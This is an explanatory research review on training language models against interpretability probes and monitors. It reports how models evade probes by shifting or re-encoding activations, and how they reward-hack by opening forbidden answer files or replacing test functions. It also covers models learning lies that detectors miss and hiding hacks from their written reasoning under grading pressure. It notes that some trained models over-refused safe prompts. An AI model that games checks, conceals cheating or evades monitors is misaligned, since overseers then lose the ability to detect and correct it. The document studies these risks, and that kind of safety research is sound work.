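With ten or fewer steps between updates, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. Accuracy right after a new deletion was 80%, close to the best possible 80.6%. The network still used the feature, but encoded it in a way that linear erasure couldn't remove.

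That comparison used one random seed. In a similar experiment with five seeds, updates every 20 steps also led to a nonlinear code after 600 to 800 steps, so the threshold depends on the setup and the length of training. At the end of those runs, accuracy right after a new deletion was 78.8% to 79.0%, at most 0.4 points below the best possible 79.2%. Linear erasure reduced accuracy so little because the network had barely reduced its use of the feature.

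The nonlinear code is useful only if a later layer can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed the block that followed the deletion, leaving only a linear head, accuracy fell to about 50%. This may be why they found no such code at the last layer of DINOv2, where the readout after LEACE was linear.

These small networks show how a nonlinear code can arise, but Fel and colleagues don't claim that DINOv2 used exactly the same code or that their three outcomes are the only ones. A model could combine a concept with several other features, or spread it across layers or positions in a text. For example, suppose a model stores two random signs, a₁ and a₂, along with b = a₁ × a₂ × c. Even a probe that uses every product of two entries finds nothing, because recovering c takes the product of all three.

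A probe that still works after a short training run may fail after a longer one. Fel and colleagues leave the effect of training length to future research, along with cases where a model deliberately deletes a representation and relearns it later. The largest model they trained had 32 billion parameters, and they consider it an open question whether their mostly favorable results will hold for frontier models.

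## Does a language model trained against a probe behave better, or only score better?

In the experiments so far, training against a frozen probe mostly improved the probe's score. Training against a continuously updated probe also made models less harmful and more honest, although some of the harmful answers disappeared because the models produced broken text instead.

### How the training works

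*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is the most detailed study. Libon and colleagues trained two small, older models to be less harmful, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 2023 and Llama 3 8B Instruct from 2024. Before training Llama, they removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, so it hardly ever refused. They also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from 2025, to be less dishonest.

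At each training step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of which invited harmful or dishonest answers. A probe gave every token of an answer a score z, where a positive score means harmful or dishonest. Training then minimized

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

The first term is called a hinge loss. A token with a score of z = 2 adds 3 to the sum and one with z = −0.5 adds 0.5, but a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing, so training stops pushing down the scores of tokens already clearly on the safe side. A smoother loss that keeps pushing those scores down slightly gave very similar results.

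The drift term, here a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty described earlier for departing from the original model's outputs on harmless requests. β was 16 for Mistral and Qwen and 4 for Llama. Training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, so each model wrote at most 800 answers.

Libon and colleagues also replaced the single linear probe with a "polytope", a set of 16 probes that classifies a token as safe only if all 16 do. One version first passes the activation through a small learned encoder, which makes the detector nonlinear.

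### Frozen and continuously updated probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful answers are from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.40. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) introduced this test because earlier ones often exaggerated how harmful a model's answers were. An answer scores high only if it would help someone do harm.

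The models evaded the frozen probe by lowering its scores on harmful and harmless texts alike. Suppose harmful texts have an average probe score of 2 and harmless texts an average of −2. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The loss on harmful texts is now about zero and the probe flags almost nothing, but the two groups are as far apart as before. Libon and colleagues saw this shift within the first five steps on Llama, where harmful and harmless answers moved together across the probe's fixed boundary.

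A continuously updated probe corrects for such a shift. After each step, the probe is trained further on labeled texts, using the current model's activations. In the example, its boundary would move from 0 to −4, and the harmful texts would be on the wrong side again. Over a full run, the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Replacing the probe with a new one after every step worked about as well, so the benefit came from fitting the probe to the current activations.

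The table shows results for single probes and for the updated nonlinear polytope. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. The last three columns are the ability benchmarks described earlier.

| Model and detector | Harmfulness | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.73 | 56% | 39% | 45% |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.61 | 54% | 44% | 45% |
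| Mistral, updated probe | 0.06 | 53% | 43% | 39% |
| Mistral, updated polytope | 0.01 | 53% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama, original without refusals | 0.76 | 61% | 50% | 58% |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.53 | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.22 | 62% | 50% | 51% |
| Llama, updated polytope | 0.05 | 62% | 56% | 51% |

For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, which still refuses, scored 0.09. DPO reduced Mistral's harmfulness to between 0.11 and 0.15, but Llama's only to between 0.52 and 0.59.

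The harmfulness scores are less precise than they look. In a separate evaluation on 40 ClearHarm prompts, the Llama model trained against an updated probe scored 0.35 instead of 0.22, and the one trained against the polytope scored 0.13 instead of 0.05. The model trained against a frozen probe scored 0.58, still much higher than the updated-probe model.

Each trained model in the table is the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original's average ability. This rule limits how much loss of ability the study can report, as in the attention experiments of Pruthi and colleagues. The experiment still shows that training can produce checkpoints with low harmfulness and nearly normal ability, though none turned up with frozen probes.

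The Llama model trained against the polytope has the same average score as the original, but its IFEval score fell by 7 points and its GSM8K score rose by 6. IFEval scores fell by 1 to 9 points in all eight models trained against updated or newly trained probes. Each score comes from only 100 prompts, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### What replaced the harmful answers?

The trained models seldom either helped with harmful requests or refused them. Libon and colleagues used simple rules to pick out garbled answers to 100 harmful prompts, then had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the rest into categories. At the selected checkpoints, the models trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of the time.

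A large share of the responses, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text. For example, one model responded to a request for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews with an introductory sentence and then counted upward from 1. Other responses only appeared to comply. A request for a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone else's computer produced plausible-looking code that called functions that do not exist. Some responses changed the subject, such as one that gave a dessert recipe in reply to a question about making a bomb.

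All of these get a low harmfulness score because nobody could use them to do harm. The fall in harmfulness is therefore real, but a low score doesn't mean the model has learned to recognize a bad request and decline it. The loss penalizes activations that look harmful but, as Libon and colleagues point out, does not specify a good answer. Garbled text can therefore avoid the penalty just as well as a polite refusal can.

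The ability benchmarks don't detect this problem because they contain no harmful requests. The damage seems mostly limited to such requests. On 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, the trained models refused at most 6% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for the original models. But this test counts only refusals, so it could miss garbled answers.

Fine-tuning on harmless data could also undo the improvement. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned some of the trained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harmfulness of the model trained against the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.11 to 0.12. They suggest, but did not test, that further training may override the small set of added parameters that contained the safety training. A company that trained a model against a probe and then taught it something unrelated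 could lose most of the benefit without noticing.

### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiment produced better answers. Libon and colleagues trained the probe on examples in which a model was instructed to deceive. They then tested Qwen3-14B on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie in other ways.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model itself believes. The test first asks about a fact in several neutral ways and takes a consistent answer as the model's belief. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, for example by making it a public relations assistant for an organization accused of wrongdoing. The honesty score is

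1 − (share of prompts on which the model lies)

A model that says something false is still honest if it believes what it says. Evasive answers don't count as lies either, so a model that lies on 40 prompts out of 100, evades on 30 and tells the truth on 30 scores 0.60.

Qwen3-14B originally scored 0.47. Training it against a continuously updated single probe raised the score to 0.63, compared with 0.70 for a nonlinear polytope and 0.75 for a linear one. The trained models were about as capable as the original.

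The score doesn't penalize evasion, so a model could raise its score by producing nonsense under pressure. Libon and colleagues checked for this and found that the answers stayed coherent and relevant. When a prompt asked for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed documents. A trained model replied that the request rested on a false claim and described the fossil evidence. In the public relations example, where the prompt demanded a one-word answer, the model's answer changed from a false "no" to a true "yes" after training.

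It isn't clear why training against a probe garbled answers to harmful requests but not answers to prompts that invited lies. The honesty experiment used a larger, newer model, and its drift term compared the model with its own earlier answers rather than with answers from a dataset. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. For each detector, Libon and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest MASK score and reported that same score. Choosing the best of up to 30 checkpoints can favor those that scored well by chance. In the harmfulness experiment, they avoided this by choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting results on another. The improvement from 0.47 to 0.75 is probably too large to be only chance, but it would likely be somewhat smaller on a new set of prompts.

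### Would a probe catch the bad answers that remain?

Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the models that had been trained against updated detectors. The table shows the best AUROC at any layer, on 250 held-out texts of each kind.

| Model and property | Original model | After training against a probe | After training against a polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
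| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

They conclude that training against a probe doesn't necessarily prevent later audits with a simple linear probe. The results show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. But the test uses a fixed set of labeled texts that other models wrote, so it doesn't show whether a probe would catch the trained model's own bad answers.

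The harmfulness texts came from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). An older model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the answers in the dataset's first release, and people labeled each one as safe or unsafe. In the larger release that Libon and colleagues used, the labelers agreed about 82% of the time, which may partly explain why even probes on the original models did not score above 0.89. The trained model only reads these texts in the refitting test, and its activations may differ when it writes a harmful answer itself.

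Training may also change which harmful answers remain. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the probe detects 90 of them. If training eliminates exactly those 90, the probe will miss all ten that remain, even though it would still detect 90% of the harmful texts in the fixed set. Real training is less selective, and an updated probe changes during training, but a high AUROC on fixed texts can't rule out a milder version of this problem.

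Refitted probes also reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the models trained against frozen probes and polytopes, although these models still gave harmful answers. The test therefore reveals little about behavior, since a model that improved and one that only evaded its probe can produce the same result.

Libon and colleagues also tested refitted probes on answers that the original models had given to the fine-tuning prompts for harmfulness, and the probes reached 0.91 to 1.00. This test is closer to what an auditor needs, but the answers still come from before the training. On MASK, a probe fitted to instructed lies reached only 0.73 with the original Qwen3-14B, and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. The figures of 0.98 and 0.99 therefore apply to lies that a prompt explicitly requested. Even before the training, such a probe was much worse at detecting the kind of lie that the honesty score counts.

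A more direct test would be to collect the harmful answers a trained model still gives, mix them with its harmless ones, and measure how many a refitted probe detects. This would require many prompts, because a model with a harmfulness score of 0.05 rarely gives a harmful answer.

Even a good result on that test would apply only to models that nobody had optimized specifically to escape detection. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that deliberate optimization can evade monitors that read activations. Some probe designs were harder to evade than others, and evasion reduced performance on a complex task, writing SQL code.

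### A repetition with a less favorable result for the old probe

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same two models and data, using a single, continuously updated probe. On the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.16 for Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 for Llama. The models kept 96% to 97% of their average ability. Mistral still answered 98% of the safe prompts used to choose checkpoints, while Llama's rate fell from 98% to 90%.

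They also tested a probe fitted before the training and never changed. On 1,000 held-out BeaverTails answers, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 for Mistral and to 0.52, close to guessing, for Llama. The AUROC fell whether the probe used in training was frozen or updated. A newly fitted linear probe scored between 0.84 and 0.86, consistent with Libon and colleagues' results.

The order of the old probe's scores must have changed, because lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't have changed its AUROC. Choosing a new threshold would therefore not have been enough to repair it. A company that trains against a probe this way should expect to replace its existing monitor, even if it updates the training probe at every step. By contrast, the old probe kept working when Fel and colleagues used its score only as a reward.

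Longer training made the old probe worse. After 400 steps on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

There was another way to evade the loss. Activation vectors grew longer during training, and the setup ignored tokens whose vectors became unusually long, so those tokens' probe scores no longer added to the loss. A low loss could therefore mean that the activations had moved outside the range where the penalty applied, even though the researchers were updating the probe. Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact figures could vary with the random seed.

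### Toxic comments and groups of probes

Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of training against probes in Gemma-3-1B, a small model from 2025 without safety training. They gave the model toxic comments from an online discussion dataset and asked it to respond. They used a separate text classifier to label each response as toxic or non-toxic.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added a frozen probe's probability of toxicity to the loss. This imitates a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered internet text without copying its tone. In the second, they used DPO. The model wrote five responses to each comment and was trained to prefer the one the probe rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. They repeated both experiments with ten probes, and also ran DPO using the text classifier instead of a probe to choose the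 responses.

The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the comments. In the table, held-out probes are ones that Wehner and Fritz fitted before the training but did not use in it.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |
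| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Adding the frozen probe to the loss hardly helped. The difference between 38% and 35% is three responses out of 100, and in other runs the rate for fine-tuning without a probe was 40%. Making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger did not consistently reduce toxicity. DPO reduced toxicity much more, and using the probes to choose the responses worked nearly as well as using the text classifier. Neither method made the model noticeably worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

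The probes used in the fine-tuning loss became only slightly less accurate. The single probe had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without the probe. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic responses alike but left their order mostly unchanged. This resembles the shift that Libon and colleagues observed with frozen probes, except that Gemma's behavior barely changed.

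A group of probes could be harder to evade than a single one, because a change in the activations that evades one probe may not evade the others. The ten probes differed considerably, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their directions, where 1 would mean identical. But using all ten did not reduce toxicity more than using one, with either DPO or fine-tuning. It raised the AUROC of held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994 with DPO and made almost no difference to it with fine-tuning. Wehner and Fritz conclude that such groups are largely unnecessary for anyone who can fit a new probe after training.

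Most surprisingly, probes worked less well after DPO with the text classifier than after DPO with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer responses with low probe scores helps preserve the features that the probes detect. The difference could also be partly noise, since they ran each experiment with only one random seed and AUROC is hard to estimate when few responses are toxic.

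Wehner and Fritz refitted these probes on activations collected while the model wrote its own responses, so they test whether an auditor could catch a trained model's own bad outputs more directly than the probes fitted to BeaverTails do. However, toxicity is usually visible in the text, so an auditor could find it without a probe. Wehner and Fritz also acknowledge that they can't tell whether DPO removed toxic reasoning from the model or only kept it out of the responses.

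## Does it matter how the training pressure reaches the model?

In experiments by Fel and colleagues, a probe lost much of its accuracy when training could change the activations through the probe's score, but it lost little when the score was used only as a reward. But in another study, a small model's activations shifted away from a probe even though the probe affected training only by lowering the reward.

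A probe's score can enter training in at least five ways. The table lists them from the tightest connection to the loosest.

| Route | What the score tells training |
|---|---|
| Gradient through the score | How to change the activations so that a given answer scores better |
| Reward, with no gradient through the score | Which of the model's answers to make more or less likely |
| Labels for preference data | Which answer in each pair to prefer |
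| Reward from a frozen copy of the model | Which answers to make more or less likely, judged by a model that never changes |
| Choice between finished models | Nothing, because the developer uses the score only after training |

### Two ways to lower the same penalty

Suppose a model responds to a request with a harmful answer 40% of the time and a polite refusal 60% of the time. A probe gives the harmful answer a penalty of 3 and the refusal a penalty of 0, so the average penalty is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Training can lower this average to 0.3 by reducing the probability of the harmful answer to 10%. It can also lower it to 0.3 by changing the activations so that the same harmful answer gets a penalty of 0.75, in which case the model still gives that answer 40% of the time.

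Fel and colleagues write the gradient of the average penalty as a sum of these two effects. With one score per answer, their formula becomes

gradient = E[ρ(z) ∇log p(y)] + E[ρ′(z) ∇z]

Here y is an answer the model writes, p(y) is its probability, z is the probe's score for it, and ρ converts the score into a penalty. E is the average over the model's answers, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The formula follows from the product rule, because the average penalty is a sum of probabilities times penalties and training can change either factor. The full version adds up the penalties for all the tokens in an answer and can give later tokens less weight.

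The first term changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes how the probe scores an answer whose wording stays the same. A developer can remove the second term by treating the score as a fixed number during training, which makes the score an ordinary reward. The probe loss of Libon and colleagues keeps the second term.

Evasion is still possible without that term, because the probe reads the current model's activations, which change with every update. The first term doesn't directly push toward a lower score for the same text, but reinforcing some answers over others can still lower that score as a side effect.

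### The same probe as a loss and as a reward

Fel and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target and told the model not to open a separate file that contained the target itself. A correct solution on the nth try earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earned nothing.

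Opening the file is a form of reward hacking, or gaming the way a task is graded. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Within ten updates, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%.

They then lowered the reward of attempts whose activations scored high along a direction associated with cheating. They computed this score from the model's own activations, with or without a gradient through the score, or from a separate frozen model's activations. All three versions almost eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file. Penalizing a random direction made no difference. Discarding the attempts that opened the file, without a penalty, worked in only one of three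 runs.

The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that came with a forbidden solution file. Ordinary training on Countdown raised the share of chess attempts that opened this file from 30% to 99%. After training with any of the three scores, the share was at most 0.4%.

The original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, started at 0.98. It fell to 0.57, close to guessing, in the version with a gradient through the score, but stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other two versions. Some of the decline probably comes from training itself, since it also occurred when the score came from a different model. A refitted linear probe reached at least 0.97 in every case.

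The harmfulness experiment described earlier gives a closer comparison because Fel and colleagues used the same probe for both kinds of training. The original probe became much less accurate when they trained the model with gradients through the probe's score. When they used the score as a reward instead, the probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 after training without a harm penalty.

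They also took a method that reduced harmfulness without a gradient through the model's own activations and added only the probe loss to it. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. They ran each setting only once, but the results all agree in direction.

Keeping an old probe at another layer as a backup may not help. The loss acted on layer 19, but old probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward because the gradient also passes through the earlier layers.

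### When a reward was enough to cause evasion

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a less favorable result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve hard programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it ran and 3 more if it passed the tests, but the model could also earn the 3 points by replacing the function that ran the tests. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

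One experiment used a probe trained on examples of cheating from other tasks and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged an answer. No gradient passed through the probe's score. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems without cheating than the original model had.

To find out why the probe failed, the researchers ran each answer through both the trained model and the original one. If the probe misses a cheating answer even in the original model, the trained model now produces a kind of text that the probe never recognized. They call this semantic evasion. If the probe gives the same text a lower score in the trained model than in the original, the activations have shifted. They call this representation evasion.

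Representation evasion appeared after semantic evasion, once cheating had become the dominant strategy. For the same text, the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1, were on average 0.24 lower in the trained models than in the original. A plain penalty on the reward was therefore enough to change the activations.

These results may be consistent with those of Fel and colleagues. A drop of 0.24 in the average score doesn't show how much worse the probe became at ranking answers, since all the scores could have fallen together. The tasks also differed in how easily the model could earn the reward honestly. In Countdown, the target was always the lowest number in the given range, so a model that noticed this could get the full reward without opening the file. Qwen3-4B initially solved only about 20% of its programming problems.

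Wong and colleagues found that the difficulty of the honest solution matters. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set. Their estimate of the rewards helps explain this. Suppose the model solves 35% of problems honestly, and a monitor catches 90% of cheating but also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. With a penalty of 3, the expected rewards are

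cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

By the same calculation, cheating is the better strategy if the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cases. If the model could solve 60% of the problems, an honest attempt would be worth 2, and the monitor would need to catch only half of cases.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it suppressed cheating. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Monitors that were right only 70% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as the real probe and a language model judge, both of which had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor's errors follow patterns that a model can exploit, unlike random errors.

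They also tried a probe trained on cheating from three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, no cheating emerged and the activations did not shift. In runs with new seeds, the penalty also suppressed cheating, but the probe's scores for the same text fell by 0.32. A company that looked only at the model's behavior would not have noticed that its probe was becoming less reliable.

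Strong penalties suppressed cheating better than weak ones but were associated with more representation evasion. With the largest penalty that scaled with the probe's score, the model degenerated in 40% of runs, giving only wrong answers that the probe scored favorably. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, prevented any measurable shift in the activations, but the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe didn't recognize.

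Wong and colleagues tested improved versions of the monitoring on two other tasks. For medical questions, they used easier problems, lowered the threshold for flagging answers, and dropped the flagged answers. The model then agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis 22.4 percentage points less often, at about the same rate as after training with no incentive to agree, and its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. For short biographies, where the model could get a higher reward by inventing details, the same approach reduced hallucination by only 9 points. The probe for this task caught only about 30% of the invented details that emerged during training.

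### Labels for preference data

A probe can also label the pairs for preference training, without any gradient passing through its score. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, this worked much better than adding the probe's score to the loss.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label preference data, then checked whether the trained model had become honest or had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. The result depended on how much the model explored new answers during training, how accurate the detector was, and how strongly training penalized drift from the original model.

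With GRPO, which trains on new answers the model writes, some models lied over 85% of the time. A detector that caught more lies, or a stronger penalty on drift, led to honest models. With DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector sensitivity. Writing new answers probably makes evasion more likely because the model can happen to write a lie that the detector misses, get rewarded for it, and produce more like it.

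Labels are of little use if the unwanted behavior isn't visible in single examples. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open language model that becomes more sycophantic during DPO. For example, it gives in more often when a user objects to its correct answer. Yet a language model used as a judge classified fewer than 1% of the training answers as sycophantic, and most of those were the rejected answers in their pairs. Removing 30,000 pairs selected by a sycophancy probe reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

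Penalizing how much the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy direction, using the Gradient × Input penalty described earlier, gave better results. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept the gains in ability. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe remained perfect. A penalty that sends a gradient through the model's internal computation can therefore leave an old monitor largely intact, at least when the penalty targets the model's reliance on the direction instead of the monitor's score.

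### A reward from a frozen copy

A frozen copy of the model from before training reads each answer the trained model writes, and a probe on the copy's activations provides the reward. Shifting the trained model's activations affects this reward only if the answers change too.

Fel and colleagues tried this in the harmfulness experiment by using the direction from the average activation on safe answers to the average on harmful ones, instead of a trained probe. The table compares this with other methods. Each cell lists the Mistral result first, then Llama's, and harmfulness is the score on ClearHarm. None of the harmful or safe prompts in the table were used to choose the checkpoints.

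| Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73; 0.72 | 91%; 89% | 0.87; 0.87 |
| DPO with labels from a text judge | 0.38; 0.52 | 91%; 90% | 0.86; 0.87 |
| Gradient through an updated probe | 0.21; 0.30 | 91%; 86% | 0.64; 0.52 |
| Reward from the current model | 0.01; 0.02 | 72%; 73% | 0.84; 0.85 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01; 0.03 | 67%; 81% | 0.84; 0.85 |

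Both kinds of reward nearly eliminated harmful answers and preserved the old probe, but the models refused more harmless requests. Models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts used to choose checkpoints, where the selection rule allowed up to 20%. Models trained with the probe loss refused 2% to 10%. Mistral did not answer a third of the new safe prompts in the table. The models kept at least 98% of their original general ability, so benchmarks alone would not have shown the increase in refusals.

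Freezing the copy made little difference in these runs. A reward from the current model, with the direction refitted after every update, did about as well on both harmfulness and the old probe. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from blocking the gradient. Freezing also doesn't stop the model from exploiting the reward through its text. After longer training, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless.

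*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT to reduce the model's hallucinations. One set of probes found factual claims in the model's answers and estimated which were false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each claim the probes flagged. Other probes read the frozen copy's activations to score the retractions and corrections. The reward was these scores multiplied by ratings of whether the text was clear and on topic.

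The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model itself making fewer mistakes. Another 13 points came from corrections that fixed false claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which improved what followed. The system also generated 32 possible corrections each time and used the one with the best probe score.

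A developer who used the trained model without the probes that monitor it would therefore benefit much less. The method is attractive mainly because scoring a correction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as checking it with a larger model that could search the web.

One worry about frozen copies is that they read only the text, not the computation that produced it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for detecting whether a hint or a malicious instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors that read the original run had an AUROC at most 0.014 higher than the best monitors that read a replay with different formatting or an added system prompt. But the replays used the same model rather than an older copy, and nobody had trained the model against the monitors. A frozen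 copy could miss more if training gave the model a new motive that didn't show in its text.

### Choosing between finished models

A developer can also use the score only to choose between trained models, not to train them. Suppose a company trains eight models and releases the one that a deception probe scores best. Choosing one model out of eight carries at most three bits of information, whereas a gradient adjusts a huge number of parameters at every step. Selection can pick a way of evading the probe that has already arisen by chance, but it can't create a new one.

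The risk grows with the number of models. If each model has a 5% chance of fooling the probe, the chance that at least one does is 34% with eight models and 64% with 20. If a model that fools the probe also gets the best score, the company will choose it.

Repeated selection can act like slow training. If developers change the rewards or settings and retrain whenever a monitor finds a problem, they gradually optimize for models that pass the monitor. Fel and colleagues mention that this indirect pressure already exists in ordinary development, but they don't measure it, and the experiments described here don't isolate its effect on probes.

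### Pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Written reasoning differs from activations because it consists of words that the model generates and then takes as input as it continues. The distinction between the two gradient terms offers less protection here, because a reward changes which words the model writes, and the developer monitors those words.

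Google saw the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a penalty for taking shortcuts that was meant for the model's answers but accidentally covered its reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

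The 61% drop is in how often certain terms appeared, not in how many hacks the model disclosed. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have shown a large improvement even though cheating had probably increased.

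In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although a single pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other settings.

Other companies have made the same mistake with less obvious results. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning in some of its training and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well people could monitor the models. The review adds that the reasoning of three Anthropic models was exposed to grading in 8% of training episodes. The damage may depend on how often the grader sees the reasoning and how much the reasoning affects the grade.

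Even limited exposure to training pressure can make later evidence harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that developers might wrongly conclude from a model's reasoning that its misbehavior was unintentional. If they then use that reasoning to start training the next model, the new model could inherit some of the concealment even if its own reasoning is never penalized.

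## Should interpretability tools be kept out of training?

Developers should probably keep some interpretability tools out of training. They need at least one check they have not used in training, and nobody can yet predict which tools will still work after a model is trained against them. A complete ban is harder to justify, because training on a probe has sometimes improved a model's behavior while leaving the property detectable by a newly fitted probe.

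### The case for a ban

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on what a tool reveals about that process. Developers need such tools to find out when a model misbehaves, and training on a tool teaches the model to defeat it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes agrees with both about today's language models.

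A deception probe measures something that usually accompanies deception, not deception itself. Many parameter settings give a network nearly the same outputs but different probe scores. Training favors whichever change lowers the loss most easily, and changing the score is often easier than changing the behavior. *The Story So Far* points out that a model can evade a linear probe by rotating a concept to a new direction or dispersing it. A developer who trains on the probe may therefore get a good score from a model that still deceives people, and can no longer use the probe to detect the deception.

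Training against a probe could leave a developer worse off than doing nothing. A developer whose probe gives a high deception score can delay the release. If it trains the score down without changing the behavior, it may release an equally deceptive model with more confidence.

### Every training signal is a proxy

A probe only approximates what developers care about, but so does everything else they train on. For example, developers train language models on ratings of their answers, and an answer can get a high rating by looking good without being good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes a similar argument from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason why developers freely train on behavior but avoid training on internals. Experiments are needed to determine whether a tool still works after it has been used in training.

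Nanda also thinks that training on internals could achieve something that training on outputs can't. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test gives the same answers as one that would behave well anyway, but the models' internals might reveal the difference.

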